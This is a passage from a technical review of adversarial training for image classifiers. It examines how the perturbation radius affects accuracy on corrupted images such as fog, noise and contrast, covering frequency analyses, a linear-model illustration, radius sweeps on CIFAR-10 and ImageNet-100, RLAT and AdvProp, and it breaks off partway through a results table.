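Low frequencies aren't the whole problem, because training on low-frequency noise doesn't fix it. Yin and colleagues measured how strongly fog changes an image at each frequency, then trained a network on random noise with the same strengths. This "fog noise" made the network more resistant to low-frequency waves on the heat map but less accurate in fog at every severity. Accuracy fell from 96.06% to 90.90% in the lightest fog and from 74.29% to 46.26% at severity 5, nearly as low as the adversarially trained model's 44.17%.

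Yin and colleagues suspect that a network can learn to ignore fine patterns more easily than coarse ones because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Another likely reason is that random noise with the same average spectrum as fog doesn't reproduce fog. Real haze reduces the contrast of whatever is behind it, while the noise brightens some regions and darkens others.

The heat map describes which corruptions adversarial training tends to help on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't show what a network needs in fog, because the network trained on fog noise improved on the map's low frequencies and still failed. A network can become more robust to noise and blur without losing accuracy on fog and contrast. AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations originally tuned for clean accuracy, improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation and reached about 95% on both fog and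 contrast, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast operations.

### Low-frequency networks that cope with fog

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, separated a preference for low frequencies from adversarial training. They measured the preference by taking the Fourier transform of the loss gradient with respect to the image, which gives the network's sensitivity to each frequency. Adding up the squared values within a band gives that band's share. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on all three datasets tested, as Yin and colleagues' account predicts. They also kept more accuracy when only low frequencies were left. On CIFAR-10 images with all but the lowest frequencies removed, an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 18.6%, while an adversarially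 trained one's fell from 81.6% to 67.5%.

The researchers then produced the same preference without adversarial examples, by adding a penalty to the training loss for the share of sensitivity outside the lowest band. They compared the resulting networks on 25 ImageNet classes, with corruptions at severity 2.

| Training of a ResNet-50 | Clean | Defocus blur | Fog | Contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
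| Ordinary | 84.6% | 59.2% | 44.6% | 40.9% |
| Adversarial, L2 radius 3 | 81.8% | 58.4% | 13.7% | 18.5% |
| Penalty favouring low frequencies | 83.8% | 71.5% | 46.7% | 46.6% |

The penalised network was slightly better than the ordinary one in fog and clearly better on contrast. The adversarially trained network lost more than 30 points in fog, so a preference for low frequencies can't be the whole cause of the failure. The comparison is small, with 25 classes and one adversarial radius, but a gap of 33 points between two low-frequency networks is hard to attribute to chance.

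One possible cause is that the penalty changes only how a network's sensitivity is divided among frequencies, while adversarial training also reduces the total. Fog and low contrast make the differences between objects fainter, so a network trained to disregard faint differences might fail whichever frequencies it uses. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly.

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) compares networks biased towards low frequencies with networks trained using neural data as a guide. The low-frequency networks shifted much further towards low frequencies but gained less adversarial robustness.

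Other results suggest that relying on coarse cues hurts performance in fog. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), removing low-frequency components from images improved a ResNet-50's performance in mild fog by up to 40%. The proposed explanation is that models learn low-frequency shortcuts in ordinary training, cues that predict the label in training images but that fog alters. In Yin and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, a filter that removed only the very lowest frequencies also raised accuracy, from 57.2% to 64.6% in fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% on low-contrast images. On CIFAR-10, a similar filter slightly reduced accuracy on both.

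The datasets also differ in which frequencies ordinary networks rely on. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are most sensitive to high frequencies and ordinary ImageNet networks to middle ones. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports a similar difference, based on the spectra of PGD perturbations. An ordinary vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, relied less on high frequencies when trained on ImageNet than when trained on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training therefore starts from a different balance of frequencies on each dataset, and the CIFAR-10 frequency results may not carry over to larger photographs.

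### Fine-tuning on blur or noise

If frequency determined which improvements transfer, training on one corruption should help with others that affect the same frequencies. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this with Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*. They use "adversarial" to describe corrupted images and did not run any attacks. They took a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned separate copies on 10,000 images each, at three strengths of blur or three of noise.

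Accuracy on new blurred images rose from 64.9% for the original network to 72.5%, 74.4% and 75.3% for copies trained on increasingly strong blur. Training on noise likewise improved accuracy on noisy images. But neither kind of training had much effect on accuracy on the other corruption or on clean images.

What this result implies for the frequency account depends on whether blur counts as a low-frequency or high-frequency corruption. Gao and colleagues call it low-frequency, which would make the lack of transfer to noise unsurprising. Yin and colleagues group it with noise as high-frequency because of what it removes from the image, and by that classification some transfer should have occurred. The test sets had only 1,000 images, so sampling error alone is around three points and could hide a small effect. Gao and colleagues also tested only one architecture and did not test fog or contrast.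 Their result shows that training on one corruption can fail to improve performance on another, but they didn't test whether training on worst-case perturbations transfers any better.

### A linear model with a best radius in the middle

Frequency may help explain which corruptions adversarially trained models handle poorly, but not how large the training radius should be. A small linear model can show how an intermediate radius might work best. The numbers below are an original illustration, not a published result.

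The design is adapted from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The data in that paper have one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features whose averages shift only slightly with the label. Pooling the weak features gives more than 99% accuracy, but an attacker who can move each one by twice its average shift can make them indicate the wrong label. The paper proves that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on clean data has at most 19% accuracy under this attack.

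In the illustration, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature has mean $y$, and each of a hundred weak features has mean $0.1y$. All the features have independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the features, $\sum_i w_i x_i$.

As with the linear unit described earlier, an attacker with L-infinity radius $e$ can lower the total, measured in the direction of the correct label, by up to $e\sum_i|w_i|$. Writing $\mu_i$ for the mean of feature $i$ when $y=1$, the accuracy under attack is

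$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\mu_i - e\sum_i |w_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}\right)$$

with $\Phi$ the normal probability used earlier. Adversarial training looks for the weights that make this as large as possible. All the means are positive, so negative weights only hurt, and the numerator becomes $\sum_i w_i(\mu_i-e)$. A feature whose mean is below $e$ can only lower that sum, so its weight should be zero. For the remaining features, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the fraction is largest when the weights are proportional to $\mu_i-e$. Therefore

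$$w_i \propto \max(\mu_i-e,\,0)$$

for any radius below the strong feature's mean of 1. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derive the same rule, which statisticians call soft-thresholding, for the best linear classifier. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) includes a proof that no non-linear classifier does better against the attack on such data.

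Suppose there is no attacker, but the test data shift in one of two ways. Shift A adds noise of standard deviation 5 to the weak features, much as sensor noise obscures faint patterns. Shift B halves the strong feature's mean, which crudely models fog weakening a coarse cue.

At radius 0.08, for example, the weights are 0.92 and 0.02. The average total is $0.92 + 100\times0.02\times0.1 = 1.12$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.92^2+100\times0.02^2}=0.94$, so clean accuracy is $\Phi(1.19)$, or 88.3%. Shift A raises each weak feature's variance to 26 and the total's standard deviation to 1.37, so accuracy falls to 79.3%. Shift B lowers the average total to 0.66, which reduces accuracy to 75.8%.

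| Training radius | Strong and weak weights | Clean | Shift A | Shift B | Average of A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 and 0.1 | 92.1% | 65.0% | 85.6% | 75.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 91.2% | 70.3% | 81.8% | 76.1% |
| 0.08 | 0.92 and 0.02 | 88.3% | 79.3% | 75.8% | 77.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 and 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 69.1% | 76.6% |

A larger radius is better under shift A because it reduces the weight on the features that the noise destroys. Under shift B, a radius of zero is best because the weak features compensate when the strong one fades. An intermediate radius is best only for average accuracy across the two shifts, which peaks at about 78.1% near a radius of 0.09. Between 0.1 and 1, the weak features have no weight, and increasing the radius changes nothing.

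The radius with the highest average depends on the shifts. If the noise in shift A has a standard deviation of 1 instead of 5, the average is highest with no adversarial training. Similarly, the best radius on CIFAR-10-C partly depends on how many of its fifteen corruptions resemble noise and how many resemble fog.

Some evidence suggests that networks drop weak features in a similar way. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes a toy network that learns to represent many features, some built to be non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly the non-robust features at every level of sparsity tested, including two where ordinary training kept every feature. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar effect in linear classifiers trained on MNIST.

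The linear model also fails to explain why small L2 budgets help. With an L2 budget, its best weights stay proportional to the means at every radius, so adversarial training doesn't change its predictions. Dobriban and colleagues prove more generally that, for two equally common classes, the ordinary optimal classifier is also the most robust one. But Kireev and colleagues improved the corruption robustness of real networks by training with a small L2 radius, so deep networks must benefit in some way that the linear model doesn't capture. The linear model can't represent a uniform loss of contrast either, because scaling every feature by the same factor never changes the sign of the total.

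### How signal strength limits the radius

At a radius of 1, even the strong feature gets zero weight, so the linear classifier has no features left to use. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, prove a comparable limit for a simplified vision transformer. Each image in their model consists of a few patches. One patch contains a signal vector $\mu$ that identifies the class, and the others contain Gaussian noise orthogonal to $\mu$. The attacker may move each patch by an L2 distance of up to $\tau$.

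What happens in training depends on how $\tau$ compares with the signal's length $\lVert\mu\rVert$:

- If $\tau$ is below roughly $\lVert\mu\rVert/\log d_h$, where $d_h$ is the width of the attention layer, training proceeds much as it does on clean images. Attention, the mechanism that weights patches by relevance, learns to pick out the signal.
- If $\tau$ is larger but still sufficiently below $\lVert\mu\rVert$, the perturbations cancel what attention would learn. It keeps weighting all patches about equally, and the network behaves like a linear model. It can still succeed, but it trains more slowly and needs a stronger signal or more data.
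- If $\tau$ reaches $\lVert\mu\rVert$, every possible classifier has an error rate of at least 25% under attack.

In the first two cases, Zhang and colleagues show that the error under attack is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\left(1-\frac{\tau}{\lVert\mu\rVert}\right)^2\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of values in a patch, $C$ is a constant and SNR is the signal's length relative to the noise. When the radius is half the signal's length, the exponent is a quarter of what it would be at radius zero, so the guarantee is much weaker. The corresponding bound for clean images doesn't contain $\tau$ at all. The theory therefore doesn't reproduce the gradual loss of clean accuracy seen in practice, and it gives no reason to expect a middle radius to beat ordinary training.

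The theory doesn't directly cover fog, because the test images come from the same distribution as the training images. The proofs require far more dimensions than training examples, a fixed output layer and an attacker who always finds the worst perturbation. Zhang and colleagues used at most 22 training examples in their experiments with synthetic data. They also ran experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but rescaled the images and added Gaussian noise to match the theory more closely.

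The recommendation is to keep the radius below the first threshold, but nobody knows the value of $\lVert\mu\rVert$ for a real photograph, which usually has many cues of different strengths. The threshold also omits a constant factor, so it can't be converted into a number such as 2/255. Finding a useful radius still requires training the same network at several radii and comparing the results.

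## Varying the perturbation radius on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100

Rusak and colleagues tested each ImageNet architecture at a single radius that someone else had chosen. Kireev and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, from scratch at each of several radii and tested every version on corrupted images. Apart from the attack, they altered the training images only with random crops and horizontal flips, so that nothing in training resembled a test corruption.

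On CIFAR-10, the researchers varied the L-infinity radius from 0.1/255 to 16/255 and the L2 radius from 0.01 to 1. They used one-step attacks at small radii and ten-step PGD at large ones, and trained only on adversarial images.

### The best radius on CIFAR-10

Ordinary training gave 74.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training gave 82.7% at a radius of 1/255 but only 73.8% at 8/255, the usual security budget. Training at 1/255 lowered accuracy on clean images slightly, from 95.1% to 93.3%.

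The result at 8/255 conflicts with the 4.6-point gain that Ford and colleagues found for the model of Mądry and colleagues. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to their smaller network and different training settings. So it isn't settled whether 8/255 helps or hurts on CIFAR-10. The advantage of a smaller radius is much clearer and doesn't depend on the small network. With a wide residual network, the best L-infinity radius gave 84.8%, compared with 75.6% for ordinary training.

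L2 training did slightly better than L-infinity training, reaching 83.4% at its best radius of 0.1. The researchers published accuracy on each corruption at each L2 radius. The averages below, calculated from those figures, separate the three noise corruptions from the other twelve.

| L2 training radius | Three noises | Other twelve | All fifteen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary training) | 52.9% | 80.1% | 74.6% |
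| 0.01 | 63.0% | 82.0% | 78.2% |
| 0.05 | 74.7% | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| 0.1 | 81.6% | 83.8% | 83.4% |
| 0.2 | 83.4% | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| 1 | 77.7% | 72.7% | 73.7% |

About two thirds of the gain at radius 0.1 comes from noise. The other twelve corruptions improve by 3.7 points on average, although fog and contrast get worse at every radius. At radius 0.5, the L2 security budget, the adversarially trained network is still 30 points more accurate than the ordinary network on noise, but it is less accurate on average across the other twelve.

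The best radius varies widely between corruptions. Accuracy on frost peaks at about 0.05, on glass blur at 0.2 and on impulse noise at 0.5. The overall optimum of 0.1 is a compromise and depends on the mix of corruptions in the benchmark, as in the linear model of the previous section. Every radius tried from 0.08 to 0.2 came within half a point of the best average accuracy, so the exact choice within that range matters little.

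Small radii also improved calibration on CIFAR-10-C. Calibration is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy, so a well-calibrated network is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The expected calibration error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across 15 bins of predictions grouped by confidence, with each bin weighted by its number of predictions. On CIFAR-10-C, this error fell from 16.6% with ordinary training to 10.8% with L-infinity training at 1/255 and 10.5% with the best L2 training. On clean images, it rose slightly, from 2.9% to between 3.7% and 3.9%.

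Some of that improvement could come from reducing overconfidence, which can also be done by dividing the network's raw scores by a constant, called a temperature, before turning them into probabilities. After the researchers fitted this constant on clean images, L2 training still had a lower calibration error on corrupted images than ordinary training, 5.8% compared with 11.3%. Calibration alone is a poor guide for choosing the radius, because a network that gave all ten classes equal probability would be perfectly calibrated. The calibration error kept falling at large radii, where accuracy was falling too.

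### A much smaller gain on ImageNet-100

Kireev and colleagues repeated the search on ImageNet-100, which consists of every tenth ImageNet class at the usual 224 by 224 pixels. A search on all 1,000 classes would have taken too much computation. For each method, the table lists the version that did best on corrupted images.

| Training of a ResNet-18 | Clean | Corrupted | Calibration error, corrupted |
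| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 86.6% | 47.5% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 86.5% | 47.7% | 12.4% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.3% | 48.4% | 9.4% |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 86.4% | 46.7% | 11.7% |
| Gaussian noise on half of each batch | 83.8% | 55.2% | 6.1% |

On ImageNet-100, the best norm-bounded adversarial training improved accuracy by 0.9 points, about a tenth of the gain on CIFAR-10. Adding random noise to half of the training images improved it by 7.7 points. L-infinity training made calibration worse, and after temperature correction the L2 network's calibration error was 6.5%, compared with 6.4% for the ordinary network.

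A gain of 0.9 points may be no larger than the variation between training runs. In the row with noise on every image, the best noise level was the smallest one tried, a standard deviation of 0.001. This is only about a quarter of one brightness step, but accuracy was 0.8 points lower than with ordinary training. The researchers attribute the drop to a kind of overfitting to the noise level, described below, but chance could also explain it. They report repeated runs only for CIFAR-10, where three runs of one method had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Picking the best of several radii also favours lucky runs.

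The scores by severity are weak evidence of a real effect. L2 training lost 0.8 points at the mildest severity and gained 1.8 and 2.5 points at the two highest. This is what one would expect if L2 training made the network slightly less accurate on nearly clean images and somewhat more stable on badly damaged ones.

The small gain isn't due to a poor choice among the radii tried. Kireev and colleagues extended each adversarial search until the best radius was no longer at the edge of the range, so the best L2 radius on ImageNet-100 was either 0.05 or 0.1, much the same as on CIFAR-10. JPEG compression in the public ImageNet-C files may hide part of a gain on noise, but the noise-trained network still gained nearly eight points on the same files. Kireev and colleagues don't establish why the benefit is so much smaller on larger photographs.

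### How a radius of 0.1 can help with noise fifty times as long

By the flat-boundary formula given earlier, a 1% error rate under noise of standard deviation 0.1 means the nearest error is about 0.23 away. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 from the original, 24 times as far. Ford and colleagues explain the difference by noting that nearly all noisy versions of an image lie close to a sphere around it. A flat boundary cuts a cap off that sphere, and the error rate is the fraction of the sphere's surface that the cap covers.

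In thousands of dimensions, almost the whole surface of a sphere lies near its equator, whichever direction is taken as north. A plane that cuts off a cap with 1% of the surface therefore passes very close to the centre. In three dimensions, the same noise would typically move a point by only 0.17, which is less than the distance to the boundary.

Moving the boundary a short way out therefore removes most of the cap. The Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C changes images by an average L2 distance of 2.2 at the mildest severity and 5.3 at the highest, which correspond to standard deviations of about 0.04 and 0.096. If a network's boundary is flat and lies 0.03 from an image, the formula gives error rates of 22% and 38% at those two severities. If training moves the boundary out to 0.1, they fall to 0.6% and 15%. Real images lie at different distances from the boundary, so these figures only illustrate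 the size of the effect.

A network's boundary could also curve. Ford and colleagues use a theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, to show that curvature can't break the connection entirely. If a network has an error rate $\mu$ below one half on versions of an image with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, then the median distance from those noisy versions to the nearest error satisfies

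$$\epsilon^* \le -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal probability function used earlier. The two sides are equal when the boundary is flat, so no other shape keeps the errors farther away. Any network that resists attacks on noisy images must therefore make few errors in noise. The theorem concerns attacks that start from noisy images, though, and adversarial training usually starts from clean ones. For those, the connection rests on the measurements described earlier, in which most images lay near the flat-boundary prediction.

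None of this directly covers blur, snow or compression. In CIFAR-10-C, the average change ranges from 0.43 for the mildest defocus blur to 12.95 for the strongest change in brightness. Kireev and colleagues suggest that a similar mechanism applies, but acknowledge that the situation is more complex than with Gaussian noise and offer no formula for the other twelve corruptions.

They tested a simpler explanation, that the benefit comes only from a flatter loss at the clean image. For a very small radius, adversarial training is nearly the same as gradient regularisation, which penalises the slope of the loss at that image. If flatness were the only cause, this penalty should produce the benefit too. The best version reached 78.3% on CIFAR-10-C, a gain less than half as large as that from L2 training, and nearly all of it was on noise. Its average on the other twelve corruptions was 80.5%,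 almost the same as the ordinary network's 80.1%.

### Gaussian noise as a rival baseline

If resisting small attacks and tolerating large noise are closely related, training on noise might work just as well and would take less compute because it needs no attack. On CIFAR-10, how well this worked depended on whether the batches also contained clean images.

A network trained with noise of standard deviation 0.05 on every image reached 92.5% accuracy on clean images and 80.5% on corrupted ones. Kireev and colleagues then measured its average loss on 1,000 test images under different amounts of noise. The loss was lowest when the noise was slightly weaker than in training, and higher when the noise was stronger or weaker than that, or absent. The network had adapted to one noise level, a failure the researchers call σ-overfitting.

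The sphere explains how this can happen. Because noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ nearly always has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, averaging the loss over such noise is almost the same as averaging it over the surface of a sphere:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sigma\sqrt{n}}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]$$

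This objective doesn't push the loss down inside the sphere, where the clean image and mildly damaged versions of it lie. Adversarial training does, because it minimises the worst loss anywhere in a ball that includes the clean image.

Leaving half of each batch clean brings the centre of the sphere back into training. This raised clean accuracy to 93.2% and accuracy on corrupted images to 85.0%. The researchers searched for the best noise level separately for each scheme, and with half the images clean the best standard deviation was 0.1, twice as large as before. In L-infinity adversarial training, by contrast, mixing in clean images brought no benefit. A batch with 75% adversarial images did about as well as one made up entirely of them, and smaller proportions did worse. (AdvProp, the method of Xie and colleagues that also mixes the two, scored 82.9%.)

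On ImageNet-100, mixing in clean images reduced the overfitting but did not remove it. The loss of the network trained on the mixture still had a local peak at a standard deviation of 0.2, about 1.6 times as high as the loss at 0.45. The noise training that Ford and colleagues tried falls between the two schemes because it adds noise to every image but draws the strength at random between zero and a maximum.

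Kireev and colleagues print the noise-trained results in grey and leave them out of the ranking because Gaussian noise is one of the fifteen test corruptions, which a network isn't supposed to see in training. They point out that dropping only Gaussian noise from the test wouldn't be enough, since training on it also helps with shot and impulse noise. This objection is sound for the overall score, but they also report results for each corruption, so a reader can drop all three noises.

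| Training, CIFAR-10 | Clean | Three noises | Other twelve | All fifteen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 52.9% | 80.1% | 74.6% |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 92.5% | 84.6% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Gaussian noise on half of each batch | 93.2% | 89.8% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 radius 0.1 | 93.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% | 83.4% |

The half-and-half scheme and adversarial training perform equally well on the twelve non-noise corruptions. Random noise is ahead overall only because of the noise corruptions, as the researchers' objection implies. But adversarial training has no advantage on the corruptions that neither method trained on.

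The researchers break their ImageNet-100 results down by severity, not by corruption, so the same check isn't possible there. Training with random noise beats L2 adversarial training by 6.8 points. For the three noise corruptions to account for the whole lead, the noise-trained network would have to be 34 points more accurate on them on average. Rusak and colleagues gained almost 20 points on Gaussian noise when they trained an ImageNet network on noise, so a lead of 34 seems unlikely. Random noise probably also helps more than adversarial training on some of the other corruptions.

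In *PRBench*, a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training in most cases protected networks from small random perturbations better than methods designed for that purpose, including training on uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise. But at the much larger noise levels of CIFAR-10-C, the half-and-half scheme is eight points better than adversarial training.

### Perturbing every layer: RLAT

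L2 distance is a poor measure of how badly a corruption damages an image. In CIFAR-10-C, the strongest brightness change has a greater L2 length than the strongest fog but does much less harm. The L2 length of elastic distortion even decreases as its severity increases. Kireev and colleagues therefore tried to replace L2 with a perceptual distance called LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares two images by the activations they produce inside a neural network:

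$$d_{\mathrm{LPIPS}}(x,x')^2=\sum_{l=1}^{\mathcal{L}}\alpha_l\,\lVert\phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\phi_l(x)$ is the output of layer $l$ of $\mathcal{L}$, and the weights $\alpha_l$ come from human judgements of which images look alike. For every group of corruptions in CIFAR-10-C except noise, this distance tracks an ordinary network's error rate more closely than L2 does.

An attack limited by LPIPS is hard to compute. No formula exists for PGD's projection step when a neural network defines the budget. The researchers avoid the problem by relaxing it, which is easiest to see with one layer. Write the network as $h(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the part up to that layer and $h$ is the rest. The attack has to solve

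$$\max_{\delta}\;L\big(h(\phi(x+\delta)),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\rVert_2\le\varepsilon$$

Now give the change in the activations its own name, $\tilde\delta=\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)$. The problem becomes a search for the most harmful $\tilde\delta$ of length at most $\varepsilon$, on the condition that some altered image $x+\delta$ really produces it. That condition is the difficult part, and the researchers drop it:

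$$\max_{\tilde\delta}\;L\big(h(\phi(x)+\tilde\delta),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\tilde\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon$$

The attacker may now change the activations in ways that no image could. Because this only adds options, the maximum is at least as high as before. The problem becomes an ordinary L2 attack on a hidden layer, for which the projection is trivial.

With several layers, each gets a perturbation $\tilde\delta^{(l)}$ and a limit $\varepsilon_l$ of its own in place of the single limit on their weighted sum. For a network with layers $g_1,\dots,g_{\mathcal{L}}$, the attack maximises

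$$L\big(g_{\mathcal{L}}(\cdots g_1(x+\tilde\delta^{(1)})\cdots+\tilde\delta^{(\mathcal{L})}),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\tilde\delta^{(l)}\rVert_2\le\varepsilon_l$$

The researchers call the method relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT). One update works as follows:

1. Set all the perturbations to zero and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, the output of the first convolution and the outputs of the residual stages.
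2. Scale each gradient to length $\varepsilon_l$ and add it at its layer, keeping the image within the valid pixel range.
3. Update the network's weights on the loss that results.

RLAT takes 1.8 hours to train on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.3 for ordinary adversarial training and 9.4 for Fast PAT, an earlier method based on LPIPS. However, RLAT is only loosely connected to human perception. It perturbs the network it is training instead of the fixed one behind LPIPS, and it limits the perturbation in each layer according to the layer's size and depth, using $\varepsilon_l=\frac{1}{l}\frac{d_l}{d_{\mathrm{in}}}\varepsilon$, where $d_l$ and $d_{\mathrm{in}}$ are the numbers of values in the layer and in the image. The researchers chose this rule because it worked better than the others they tried.

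RLAT alone was 0.7 points better than L2 training on CIFAR-10-C and 0.4 points better on ImageNet-100-C. The researchers also added RLAT to AugMix, which trains on blends of several randomly transformed copies of each image. AugMix has an optional consistency term that penalises the network when its predictions differ between versions of the same image.

| Accuracy on corrupted images | CIFAR-10, without RLAT | CIFAR-10, with RLAT | ImageNet-100, without RLAT | ImageNet-100, with RLAT |
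| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crops and flips only | 74.6% | 84.1% | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| AugMix | 86.6% | 88.5% | 52.3% | 54.8% |
| AugMix with consistency term | 88.6% | 89.6% | 59.3% | 61.1% |

AugMix without adversarial examples beats RLAT alone on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, RLAT adds much less to AugMix than to ordinary training, so the two methods must correct many of the same errors. On ImageNet-100, RLAT adds more to AugMix (2.5 points) than to ordinary training (1.3 points). With the consistency term, RLAT lowered clean accuracy there from 88.4% to 87.1%.

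Most of the gain over AugMix on CIFAR-10 doesn't depend on the perceptual part of RLAT. Plain L2 adversarial training on top of AugMix scored 88.3%, 0.2 points less than RLAT. With the consistency term added, the gap was 0.6 points.

### Choosing the radius on the test corruptions

In all these comparisons, Kireev and colleagues chose the radius that did best on the same fifteen corruptions they used to report results. This uses information about the test that wouldn't be available in practice, and it favours any method with a setting to tune over the ordinary network, which has no comparable setting. The practice was common in earlier work.

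As a check, the researchers chose the radius again using only the benchmark's four additional corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed saturation. They did this for L-infinity training, L2 training and RLAT on both datasets, and got the same radius in five of the six cases. For L-infinity training on ImageNet-100, they got a different radius with the same test accuracy, 47.7%.

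This largely answers the objection for CIFAR-10, where the gain is eight or nine points and neighbouring radii give similar results. It doesn't show that the same radius would suit a different kind of shift, because speckle noise closely resembles the three test noises and Gaussian blur resembles defocus blur. Someone who expects mostly fog would want a different radius, or no adversarial training at all.

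### Renditions, stylised images and unfamiliar classes

The researchers also tested the ImageNet-100 networks on other kinds of shifted images. They kept the radii they had chosen on corrupted images and used only the classes that the test sets share with ImageNet-100.

| Training | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Stylized-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 5.9% | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 5.0% | 33.2% | 18.1% |
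| Adversarial, L2 | 5.5% | 33.2% | 17.7% |
| RLAT | 6.3% | 33.1% | 17.7% |
| Gaussian noise on half of each batch | 5.7% | 32.6% | 18.9% |

Adversarial training made no difference on artistic renditions and helped by one to one and a half points on stylised images. On ImageNet-A, the differences were too small and inconsistent to mean much. Kireev and colleagues note that all the methods might do better with settings chosen for each test set.

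For renditions, a larger radius may be needed. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* compares ResNet-50s trained on full ImageNet with the same settings except for the attack. It relates their accuracy to shape bias, the share of correct answers that follow an object's shape when shape and texture point to different classes. Among the adversarially trained networks, average accuracy on renditions, sketches and stylised images was highest when shape and texture counted about equally, and lower when either dominated. A network's shape bias seemed to follow the perturbation budget used in training, so some intermediate budget did best. On clean and corrupted images, these networks were less accurate the more they relied on low frequencies.

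Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, used much the same collection of networks to study whether a classifier can recognise unfamiliar inputs. They tested 56 ResNet-50s, including networks trained at L2 radii from 0 to 5, on inputs from outside the ImageNet classes. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, which is 50% for guessing.

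The score was 88.9% at radius zero and stayed between 88.4% and 88.9% for radii up to 0.1, so very small radii didn't improve it. The score fell to 86.0% at a radius of 1 and about 74% at 5, while clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to about 56%. The study doesn't measure accuracy on shifted images, because its unfamiliar inputs have no correct ImageNet label. A network could become better at recognising a dog in a noisy photograph without becoming better at detecting that an object belongs to none of its training classes.

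## Adversarial images as extra training data in AdvProp

Adversarial training with a small radius raised accuracy on corrupted images by eight or nine points for CIFAR-10 but by less than one for ImageNet-100. Xie and colleagues got much larger gains on the full ImageNet with AdvProp (adversarial propagation). This method trains on every clean image and an adversarial version of each, using separate normalisation layers for the two kinds of image.

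### Batch normalisation

A batch normalisation layer keeps a network's intermediate values in a steady range while training changes the weights. It works on one channel at a time, a channel being the output of one learned filter. For a value $x$ in a channel, it computes

$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the current mini-batch, the group of images in one training update. The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the offset $\beta$. During training the layer also records running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. At test time it uses those averages, so the prediction for one image doesn't depend on the others.

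Mixing clean and adversarial images in a batch can therefore produce a mean that fits neither. If a channel has a mean of 1 on clean images and 3 on adversarial ones, a layer given equal numbers of both records a mean of 2. Xie and colleagues suspected that this mismatch was why earlier attempts to train on both had lowered accuracy on clean images.

### One AdvProp update

An AdvProp network has two sets of batch normalisation layers, main and auxiliary, and a single copy of everything else. One update works as follows:

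1. Take a clean mini-batch and run PGD against the network with the auxiliary layers in use, which gives an adversarial version of each image.
2. Run the clean images through the main layers and compute their loss.
3. Run the adversarial images through the auxiliary layers and compute theirs.
4. Add the two losses and update all the weights.

The filters learn from both kinds of image, and each set of normalisation layers learns from only one kind. After training, the researchers discard the auxiliary layers, so the finished network is the same size as an ordinary one.

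### Results on ImageNet and shifted images

Xie and colleagues tested AdvProp mainly on EfficientNets, a family of networks that runs from the small B0 to the large B7. Each cell shows the result of ordinary training first, then the result of AdvProp.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-C, mCE (lower is better) | ImageNet-A | Stylized-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B0 | 77.3% → 77.6% | 70.7 → 66.2 | 6.7% → 7.1% | 13.1% → 14.6% |
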